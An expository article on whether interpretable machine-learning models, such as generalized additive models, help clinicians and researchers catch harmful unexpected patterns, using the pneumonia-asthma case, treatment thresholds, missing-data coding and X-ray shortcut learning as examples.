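# Whether interpretable models help experts catch errors when a model finds patterns they did not expect

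## What an interpretable model shows, and what counts as an unexpected pattern

Interpretable machine learning deals with predictive models that a person can read. A predictive model is a rule that a computer program fits to past records to estimate something unknown about a new case. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to die or to come back within a month, and courts in the United States use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The program keeps whatever relationships in the records improve its predictions. Some are relationships no doctor or judge would have guessed, and a few would lead to bad decisions if anyone relied on them.

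People often argue for readable models on the grounds that experts who can see how a model works will find the bad relationships and stop them. To do that, experts have to notice the odd relationship, understand it, judge it correctly and then act on that judgement, and they can fail at any of these steps.

### Interpretable models and black boxes

An interpretable model is a model whose workings are simple enough for a person to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of three if-then rules that predict rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. A program found the rules by searching data, but a person could apply them by hand. Rudin reports that they predict about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use for the same purpose. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors and its formula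 is proprietary, so it is a black box, meaning a model whose workings the user cannot see or cannot follow. Deep neural networks are black boxes even when their code is public, because their calculations are too complicated to follow.

A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a black box's prediction. For a network that labels photographs, a common form is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influence the label. Rudin reproduces two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture matters but not what the network does with it. Other methods also work on tables of numbers. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the Shapley value,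 which is the average change in a prediction from adding one input, and the local approximation, a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs near a single case.

The three rules are what makes the prediction, whereas a post hoc explanation is a second piece of software that may misdescribe the black box. Rudin argues that some mismatch is unavoidable, since an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Even a close match can mislead. Age and criminal record correlate with race in American data, so an explanation that uses race might reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it, and an expert who objected to the explanation would be objecting to something the model does not do.

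### Reading a generalized additive model

Much of the medical work on this subject uses one family of interpretable models, the generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM has one separately learned curve for each input, and the prediction comes from adding up the heights of the curves:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fj(xj)

Here y is the outcome, 1 for a death and 0 for survival, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The xj are the inputs, such as age or temperature. Each fj is a risk function, a curve that shows how much one input raises or lowers the predicted risk. The number b0 is a baseline, and the link function g converts the probability to the scale on which the terms are added.

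For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and log-odds of −2.197. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a total score s back into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, −1 gives 27%, and −3 gives just under 5%. One extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. It raises a patient's risk from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

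*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) modelled the risk of death in a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. The model's baseline score, in log-odds, is close to −2.2. The curve for age is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If every other term contributed nothing, a patient of 40 would score −2.47, a risk of about 8%, and a patient of 86 would score −1.85, a risk of about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds a full point or more, which would raise the older patient's risk to at least 30%. The paper centres every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A value above zero therefore means more risk than average, and an analyst can delete one curve without biasing the predictions as a whole.

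The pneumonia model is technically a GA2M, a GAM with extra terms for pairs of inputs, which appear as heat maps instead of curves. Its 46 inputs allow 1,035 pairs, and it uses ten of them. One is age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest and declines with age, while among patients without cancer it rises with age.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing genetic sequences with GAMs, suggests reading such graphs by finding where a curve changes and then checking how many examples support each change. The curves describe association, not cause. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of them would change shape if an analyst added or removed a correlated input and retrained the model.

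Some GAMs are also much easier to read than others. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the graphs from current GA2M software are often so jagged that practitioners cannot check them against what they know about the field. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley, and it was about as accurate as ordinary GAMs on six datasets.

### Four things an unexpected pattern may be

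An unexpected pattern is a relationship in a model that experts in the field did not predict or that contradicts what they believe. Calling a pattern unexpected does not settle whether the model or the experts are wrong. The right response depends on whether the pattern is an accident of the sample, a product of how staff recorded the data, a true association that misleads in the intended use, or a real discovery.

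Accidental patterns arise because a flexible model can overfit, which means it fits the quirks of one dataset and then does poorly on new data. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk drops above the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop is not real, because the data contain very few patients over 95 and the error bars there are wide enough to allow a flat line. But they also say the drop could be real, because people who live that long may be unusually robust. The obvious test is to retrain the model on a different sample.

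Recording habits can produce stranger results. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined the heart-rate curve of a GAM for pneumonia deaths. The curve added 0.22 to the risk score for heart rates between 38 and 125, a range that covers nearly every healthy adult, and was lowest, at −0.04, for a heart rate of zero. The database stored missing heart rates as 0, and the rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered it normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so in that range the curve only connected the dangerous values on either side. Previous users of the data had not noticed this.

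According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a doctor orders a laboratory test sometimes predicts death better than the result does. Hospitals collect routine samples in the early morning, so a test at another hour often means that someone was worried about the patient.

Some patterns are harder to deal with because they are true of the patients in the records but still a bad guide to action. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk that draws on the records of more than 400,000 people. The model estimates a 15% risk for a certain 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. If the entry for medication is changed to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. The association is real, probably because people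 who take these drugs have more often had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, which is not among the model's inputs. But it gives her no reason to stop taking the drugs. Another such pattern is that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, apparently because they received more intensive care.

Finally, experts may have something to learn from an unexpected pattern. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on electrocardiograms, routine hospital tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Scientific American reported that the data consisted of more than 440,000 tracings from roughly 180,000 Swedish patients, together with death certificates. The network identified a group of about 2.2% of patients whose annual rate of sudden cardiac death reached 7%, compared with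 4.6% among patients flagged by the standard ultrasound test. The signal held up in data from the United States and Taiwan, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the sample or a peculiarity of Swedish equipment. Part of it is visible as a slurring at the end of one wave in one lead of the tracing, which nobody had described before. Patient Care Online (2026) advised primary care doctors not to change their practice yet, because trials have not shown how to use the finding.

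The shape of a curve seldom shows which of these explanations is right. Caruana and colleagues point to two small jumps in the age curve, at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 may reflect changes in activity and health insurance at retirement. The jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. The graph alone can't settle either question, and the researchers leave both open.

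### Why an error depends on the use

An error here is a prediction or learned pattern that would lead to a wrong decision in the model's intended use. So a pattern can be an error even if it is faithful to the data, and an absurd pattern can be harmless. Chen and colleagues make this point about the heart-rate curve. If hospitals keep storing every normal rate as 0, no patient will fall in the range where the curve is wrong. But if a new record system stores the true figure, say 80, the same model will overstate the risk of patients with normal heart rates.

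Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such faults. Developers hold back some of the records as test data and measure how well the model predicts the outcomes in them. But these records usually come from the same hospitals, with the same habits of treatment and record-keeping, so a model that uses a pattern created by those habits scores better on the test. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, attributes the problem to what the model predicts. The records show what happened to patients under the care each received, but a doctor deciding whom to admit wants to know what would happen if all of them received the same care. A model could therefore predict every outcome in the test data correctly and still not estimate what the doctor needs to know.

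Monitoring a model after its introduction may not help either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

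Suppose, for illustration, that the two types of tumour are equally common and that, when everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Under the new policy, patients with slow tumours do as well as before, but survival in the other group falls to 20%. A standard measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though more patients die. In a simplified setting with two groups of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC never falls when a hospital stops giving everyone a treatment that helps both groups and gives it only to the group with the better predicted outcome.

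### Reviewing a model and checking a case

An unexpected pattern is a feature of a model, unlike an unusual case, which is an input to the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used unusual cases in experiments where laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, whose inputs included floor area and number of bathrooms. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. To correct the mistake, participants had to notice something odd about the apartment, but they did not have to find anything odd in the model.

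People can look for errors at two points. In model review, experts inspect the patterns a model has learned and decide which to keep, change or remove before anyone uses the model. In case-by-case checking, a user decides whether to follow the prediction for one patient or item. The typical failure in case-by-case checking is overreliance, which means following a wrong prediction when the user could have done better.

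Caruana and colleagues illustrate both tasks. Their pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to go through them all. A second model, which predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000, so the researchers show only the six terms that contribute most to the prediction for each of three patients. One patient has a 93% predicted probability of readmission, and the terms that contribute most are counts of earlier hospital stays, with 40 in total and 19 of them in the past twelve months.

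A reviewer judges a curve without reference to a particular patient. This requires knowing how the data came about, and a mistake can affect every later patient to whom the curve applies. A doctor who checks a single prediction may know things about the patient that are missing from the record, but sees only the terms that matter for that patient, and so will not see a curve that is badly wrong for some other group. Post hoc heat maps make such faults even harder to notice, because each map covers one image and a reviewer would have to compare many of them before suspecting a general fault.

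Evidence about one task therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. A panel of specialists might reliably reject a false curve in a meeting but still follow a wrong prediction about an individual patient on a busy ward. A clinician with a good record of overruling bad predictions may have no basis for judging whether the drop in risk after the age of 100 is real.

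## The argument that transparency lets experts catch errors, and the pneumonia case behind it

The usual argument for interpretable models is about model review, and it rests on four premises:

1. Experts notice the pattern among everything else the model has learned.
2. They understand it, which means knowing what the model does with the input and how the data came to contain the relationship.
3. They judge correctly whether it is an error in the intended use.
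4. They act on the judgement by changing the model, restricting its use or refusing to use it.

Each step depends on the one before, so modest failure rates compound. If experts succeeded at each step a hypothetical 80% of the time, they would stop only about 41% of harmful patterns. They can also mistakenly delete a pattern that was a real discovery.

Experts who distrust a black box can still test it, for example by changing one entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the prediction changes. This argument for interpretable models therefore requires evidence that experts catch more errors by reading a model than by testing one they cannot read.

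### Who makes the argument

*Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), a talk, describes a hypothetical model trained on the records of a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data. Caruana argued that the model was not safe to use on real patients because a "human expert MUST be able to understand and edit model before use", since most datasets contain relationships that are true of the records but can still hurt patients.

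Rudin similarly argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because of the weaknesses of post hoc explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue more generally that people need interpretability when the formal problem leaves out something they care about. A program that minimises prediction errors optimises only for the goal its developers wrote down. Nobody can write down everything that makes a model safe or fair, so a person has to inspect the model.

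*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to checking individual cases. They argue that when a clinician and a system disagree about a patient, an explanation shows the clinician which factors produced the recommendation and whether those factors make clinical sense. This should help resolve the disagreement, whichever side is wrong, and make false positives and false negatives easier to spot. But they expect it to work mostly for systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training data, and much less for random ones. They also concede that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with a system. The paper is a conceptual analysis without an experiment, and it uses "explainability" to cover post hoc explanations as well as interpretable models.

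Bektaş and Gönen (2025) restate the argument in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*. They write that an interpretable model lets people verify that its reasoning agrees with medical knowledge, or discover something new, such as a gene pathway linked to a poor prognosis. A black box may exploit spurious correlations that nobody detects until they cause errors.

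### The Pittsburgh pneumonia project

Caruana's main example comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home with antibiotics, which cost far less than hospital care. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting death in the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They built the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

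One of the eight methods was a program that learns if-then rules. A typical rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, found that overall accuracy was a poor guide to choosing among sets of such rules. The most accurate set, at 89.9%, labelled 98.9% of the test patients low-risk, and 422 of them died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so the researchers made the program treat a death in that group as 30 times as serious an error as labelling a survivor high-risk. The resulting rules labelled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 (about 1%) died, though overall accuracy fell to 44.6%.

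Adjusting the costs closed one gap between the formal problem and the real one, but another remained because every patient in the records had been in hospital, while the doctors wanted to know who would be safe at home. The project relied on the assumption, stated in the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have provided ideal data, but the researchers rejected this as unethical.

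### The asthma rule and the decision not to use neural nets

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule-learning program learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors believe the opposite, but the rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on the same case, describes the lower risk as real "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

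This is confounding by treatment, which violates the project's assumption about home care. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care.

The most accurate models in the project were neural nets that learned to predict several related outcomes at once. The researchers reasoned that if the rule program had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural nets must have learned it too. They could correct this by retraining the nets without the asthma patients, dropping asthma as an input, or relabeling the asthma patients as deaths, although relabeling would confuse intensive care with dying. But they worried because they could not tell what else the nets had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, which could lead a net to recommend sending them home.

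They decided to use only models they could read, such as logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or make it positive.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that this decision gave up a lot of accuracy on one dataset, where the neural net had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02. The larger gap appears to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used 1,601 patients to build 11 models of death, severe complications and emergency admission to intensive care. The best neural net scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 with only 1,200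 patients, and the researchers suspect that its method of selecting inputs caused the drop. The rule-based model scored 0.851, and its difference from the neural net was not statistically significant. In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The project therefore gave up less accuracy for readability than the figures of 0.86 and 0.77 imply.

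The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, favours the neural net. The net recommended hospital for 43% of its 686 test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59%. The researchers estimated that a reduction of this size would save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. This assumes that the patients the net would send home would have done as well there as they did under the care they received. Of these 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state the assumption openly and call the results preliminary, but it is a version of the assumption that fails for patients with asthma.

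The asthma rule appears in neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper, although both list asthma among the inputs. The detailed account dates from 2015 and leaves out who noticed the rule and how. Those details would be useful because the rule sets in the 1997 comparison each contained between 90 and 427 rules. Finding a dangerous rule among several hundred takes some effort or luck, even though each one is easy to read.

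### Repairing the model

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on data from the same 14,199 patients, using the original training and test split. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Two black-box methods, random forests and LogitBoost, scored 0.846 and 0.849. So on this dataset, using an interpretable model did not reduce accuracy.

Like the earlier models, the GA2M had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. The researchers say an analyst can fix this by deleting the asthma term, which amounts to setting it to zero, or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

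How much difference would a deletion make? Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, reanalysed the same patients with GAMs and found that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. On the log-odds scale this is a term of ln(0.8), or about −0.22. Suppose a patient with asthma has a total score of −1.5. Deleting the term raises the score to −1.28:

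With the asthma term: 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 18.2%

Without it: 1/(1 + e^1.28) = 21.8%

The calculation is slightly simplified. The GA2M centres each term on zero, so part of the 0.22 gap appears as a small positive value for patients without asthma. If a tenth of the patients had asthma, the term would be −0.20 for them and +0.02 for everyone else, and deleting the term would raise this patient's risk to 21.4%.

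A hospital would presumably admit this patient either way. The repair matters more for patients near the cutoff for admission. Suppose the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 1%, and a patient's predicted risk is 1.2% without the asthma term. With the term, the prediction falls to 0.96% and the patient goes home.

Deleting the asthma term sets it to zero, so the model treats patients with asthma like otherwise identical patients without it. This does not recover the risk they would face without intensive care. If, for illustration, asthma doubled the odds of death for patients at home, the correct term would be ln(2), or +0.69, and the patient with a risk of 21.8% after the deletion would have a risk of about 36%. The records contain nobody who stayed at home, so whoever redraws the graph has to supply the correct value from medical knowledge. The baseline and the other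 curves would still describe patients who received hospital care.

Asthma can also affect the prediction through other inputs, such as wheezing and a count of how many of ten listed conditions, including asthma, a patient has. Deleting the asthma term leaves the curves for both in place. These correlations suggest why Caruana insists that developers keep potentially offending inputs in the model. If they removed asthma before training, part of its effect could shift to wheezing or the number of conditions, where a reviewer would be less likely to recognise it.

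The developers cannot confirm the repair with their test data, because those data come from the same hospitals as the training data. The repaired model will probably score a little worse than the faulty one, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have a reason to undo the repair.

### Why asthma was an easy case

Any doctor could have said in advance that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, so judging the rule took no special skill once someone had seen it. The explanation was also familiar to people who worked in hospitals. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well experts judge patterns whose correct interpretation is uncertain, such as the small jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86.

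The researchers on the original project caught the asthma pattern in the 1990s but did not recognise similar patterns in the same pneumonia data. In the GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in the odds at 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for chest pain, which correspond to terms of about −0.20 and −0.36. They report that these effects do not depend on the type of model. The effect of chest pain was larger than that of asthma, and the effect of chronic lung disease was nearly as large as asthma's.

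The published accounts do not establish why the other patterns went unnoticed at the time. The rules and regression weights may have shown them without anyone noticing, or the neural nets may have learned patterns that the readable models did not contain. Caruana raises the second possibility in the 2017 talk when he asks what other bad patterns the rule-based system might have missed. If that is what happened, reading a simple model is not a reliable way to find out what a more complex model has learned from the same data.

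In the argument's favor, the GA2M did reveal the two patterns, and a reader can go through all its graphs without knowing beforehand what to look for. This is a real advantage over testing a black box, where someone first has to think of what to test. But the readers in 2015 included Caruana, who had known about asthma since the 1990s and had good reason to look for similar patterns. The case therefore doesn't show whether a doctor who had never heard of the asthma rule would question the graph for chest pain.

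Caruana and colleagues suspected but had not confirmed that patients with lung disease or chest pain received earlier and more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, they would remove or redraw the model's terms for both. Lengerich and colleagues also attribute the effects of these terms to treatment.

The chest pain term may be hard to judge because its label is ambiguous. "History of chest pain" suggests heart trouble, but the corresponding entry in the input list of the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues is "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the two labels refer to the same input, a reviewer who had only the graph and its title could read the curve correctly but look for the wrong explanation.

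The case also has no comparison group. To show that readability made the difference, someone would have to give similar experts a black box built from the same data and find that they missed the asthma pattern. They might have caught it, because anyone worried about asthma could have changed that entry from "no" to "yes" in a few records and checked whether the neural net's predicted risk fell. Caruana and colleagues do not report such a test, and infer what the nets had learned from what the rule program had learned.

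Successes are also easier to find than failures. When experts read and approve a model but overlook a harmful pattern, nobody can report the mistake unless someone discovers the pattern later, as happened with chest pain and lung disease.

The case best supports the last premise, that experts act on their judgement, because the researchers did hold back their most accurate models. But they were deciding whether to put a model into a clinical trial, and they had much more time and authority to refuse than doctors have when they receive a prediction during a shift.

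The 1997 paper proposed a more direct test of whether a model helps, which was to give the decision aid to a random half of the clinicians and compare deaths, serious illness and the number of patients treated at home. To test the argument for transparency, researchers would also have to vary whether clinicians could see how the model worked.

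## How clinical data produce patterns that nobody expected

The asthma pattern arose because hospitals sensibly gave more care to patients who seemed most at risk. Other practices and equipment also affect the data. Doctors start treatments at round-number thresholds, staff leave normal results out of the record, and each hospital has its own X-ray equipment. A model trained on the records learns these effects along with the biology. How a pattern arose determines whether someone reading the model could notice it and would have a reason to object to it.

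### Treatment that hides a risk

Some invented numbers show how confounding by treatment works. Suppose that, without intensive care, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with a certain chronic condition and 11% of everyone else. Doctors know the condition is dangerous, so they give intensive care to 95% of the patients who have it, and this cuts their risk to 8%. The death rate in the records for the whole group is then:

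0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 8.6%

The death rate is 8.6% in this group and 11% among everyone else, so the model learns that the condition protects people. It estimates these patients' log-odds of death at about 0.27 below everyone else's, but without intensive care they would be 0.70 above. A larger dataset would not correct the mistake, because the group's death rate really is 8.6%.

The mistake looks strange only if enough people receive the treatment. In this example, the condition appears protective once more than 75% of the group receive intensive care. If 70% received it, the observed risk would be 11.6%, and the condition would seem very slightly harmful, with a difference of +0.06 instead of +0.70. A hospital that relied on this model could still send home people who needed intensive care. But the effect would be in the direction doctors expect, so a reviewer would have little reason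 to question it. Experts who look for surprising patterns will tend to find the cases where nearly everyone received an effective treatment and miss those where fewer people did.

### Treatment that starts at a threshold

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so treatment can only raise or lower its term. With a continuous measurement, such as a blood test, treatment can change the shape of the whole curve. Lengerich and colleagues studied what happens when doctors start a treatment once a measurement passes a round number. They point out that APACHE II and SOFA, two severity scores for intensive-care patients, both have a cutoff of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

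The researchers simulated eight situations, one for each combination of four assumptions about how a treatment helps and two assumptions about how closely doctors follow the threshold. The table below gives an example with invented numbers. Untreated risk rises steadily with the measurement, while treatment holds the risk at 20%. Doctors should therefore start treatment at 4, where the two risks are equal, but their threshold is 5. Under a strict rule, they treat everyone from 5 upwards and nobody below. Under a loose rule, the share of patients they treat rises evenly from none at 4 to all at 6.

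| Level | Risk if untreated | Observed risk, strict rule | Observed risk, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4.5 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| 5.0 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 5.5 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| 6.0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under the strict rule, observed risk climbs to almost 25% just below the threshold, then drops to 20%. Under the loose rule, it peaks at a measurement of 5 and then falls. A model trained on either set of records would show risk falling as the measurement gets worse, although untreated risk never falls.

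Lengerich and colleagues found sudden jumps and reversals of direction in the pneumonia data. Predicted risk jumps when systolic blood pressure drops below 80 mmHg. It also rises steeply as blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a waste product that the kidneys remove, goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80. The change around 40 is sharper for men than for women, which the researchers interpret as a sign that doctors followed the threshold more strictly for men. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL is associated with a lower risk of death, even though it indicates advanced kidney failure.

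They then compared three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The versions contributed 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations. Some of the odd shapes faded over time. The steep rise for BUN shrank, and jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though one at 80 remained.

The curve for sodium kept its odd shape in all three versions. A healthy level is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and risk rises above 145, as doctors would expect. But risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. For creatinine, the reversal grew stronger. In the newest version, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and drops sharply at very high levels.

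For the newest version, the researchers also plotted how often patients received certain treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about 150, where the risk begins to fall. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6.

These plots show that care changes near the points where the curves bend, but they don't prove that the changes in care cause the bends. The match is good for sodium but looser for creatinine, because the risk is highest just after the first rise in dialysis. Another possible explanation for the creatinine curve is that many people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and are on regular dialysis, so they may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause would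 require prospective studies, and that some of the jumps may reflect sparse data.

The sodium curve would be dangerous in a model used to decide who gets treatment first, because it could move care away from patients who survive because of it. But the researchers also see a use for such curves. If the treatment for very high creatinine works, the hump in the creatinine curve may mark patients with moderately high levels who would benefit from getting it sooner.

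### Gaps and timing in the records

Other patterns come from the way staff collect and store data. Most patients in the pneumonia dataset have a blood urea nitrogen (BUN) of 0, because the database stored missing results as zero, as it did for heart rate. The GA2M that Caruana and colleagues built predicts a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. A reader who took the zeros for real measurements would wrongly conclude that patients with no urea in their blood are the safest.

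Caruana and colleagues noticed the gap in the heart-rate data because the graph looked unusual, but they were unsure what risk the model should predict there. An expert can recognize that the curve is wrong without being able to determine the correct value from the records.

A zero for BUN often means that a doctor decided not to order the test. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well such decisions predict survival, using 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having the test on record, whatever the result, was a statistically significant predictor of whether the patient was alive three years later. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine checkups,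 such as cholesterol.

The researchers also fitted GAMs to compare each test's result with its timing (the hour, day of the week and time since the previous test) as predictors. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of those tests.

One example is the white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection and other illnesses. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. and 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at that time. Survival differed even more with the time between tests. It was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, and 95.3% after a high count taken at least a year after the previous one.

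Agniel and colleagues found that the setting, such as a hospital ward or a clinic, explained some but not all of the effect of the hour. Each of their models used only one kind of test, so timing might add less to a model that had the patient's whole record. Still, a model that relies on timing partly repeats the judgement of the doctor who ordered the test. This is fine for estimating survival in a research project but of little use to a doctor deciding whether a patient needs attention. The model's predictions could also become less accurate if the hospital changed its testing schedule.

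Researchers have mistaken such patterns for biological ones. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced the rhythm at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

Filling in missing test results does not necessarily hide from a model which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that first estimates the results of tests patients did not have and then predicts complications. The paper reports that the prediction step still had partial access to information about which tests were ordered.

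### Shortcuts in X-rays

Images also carry traces of how hospitals work, but nobody lists them as inputs. A neural network receives the whole image and can use anything in it, including shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, without using the X-rays, would therefore achieve an AUC of 0.861.

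A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. When it was tested on each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana.

Another network identified the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH cases. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

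To test whether pneumonia networks use such clues, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new data from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on data from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gain at the original hospitals is strong evidence that the network had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

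Training a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were in inverted colours. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images afterwards.

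Early COVID-19 datasets made shortcuts almost unavoidable, because many developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach with 408 positive X-rays, gathered from published papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

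Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose or fell with the marker, and changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. This is better evidence than a heat map because it measures how changing the suspected cue affects the prediction.

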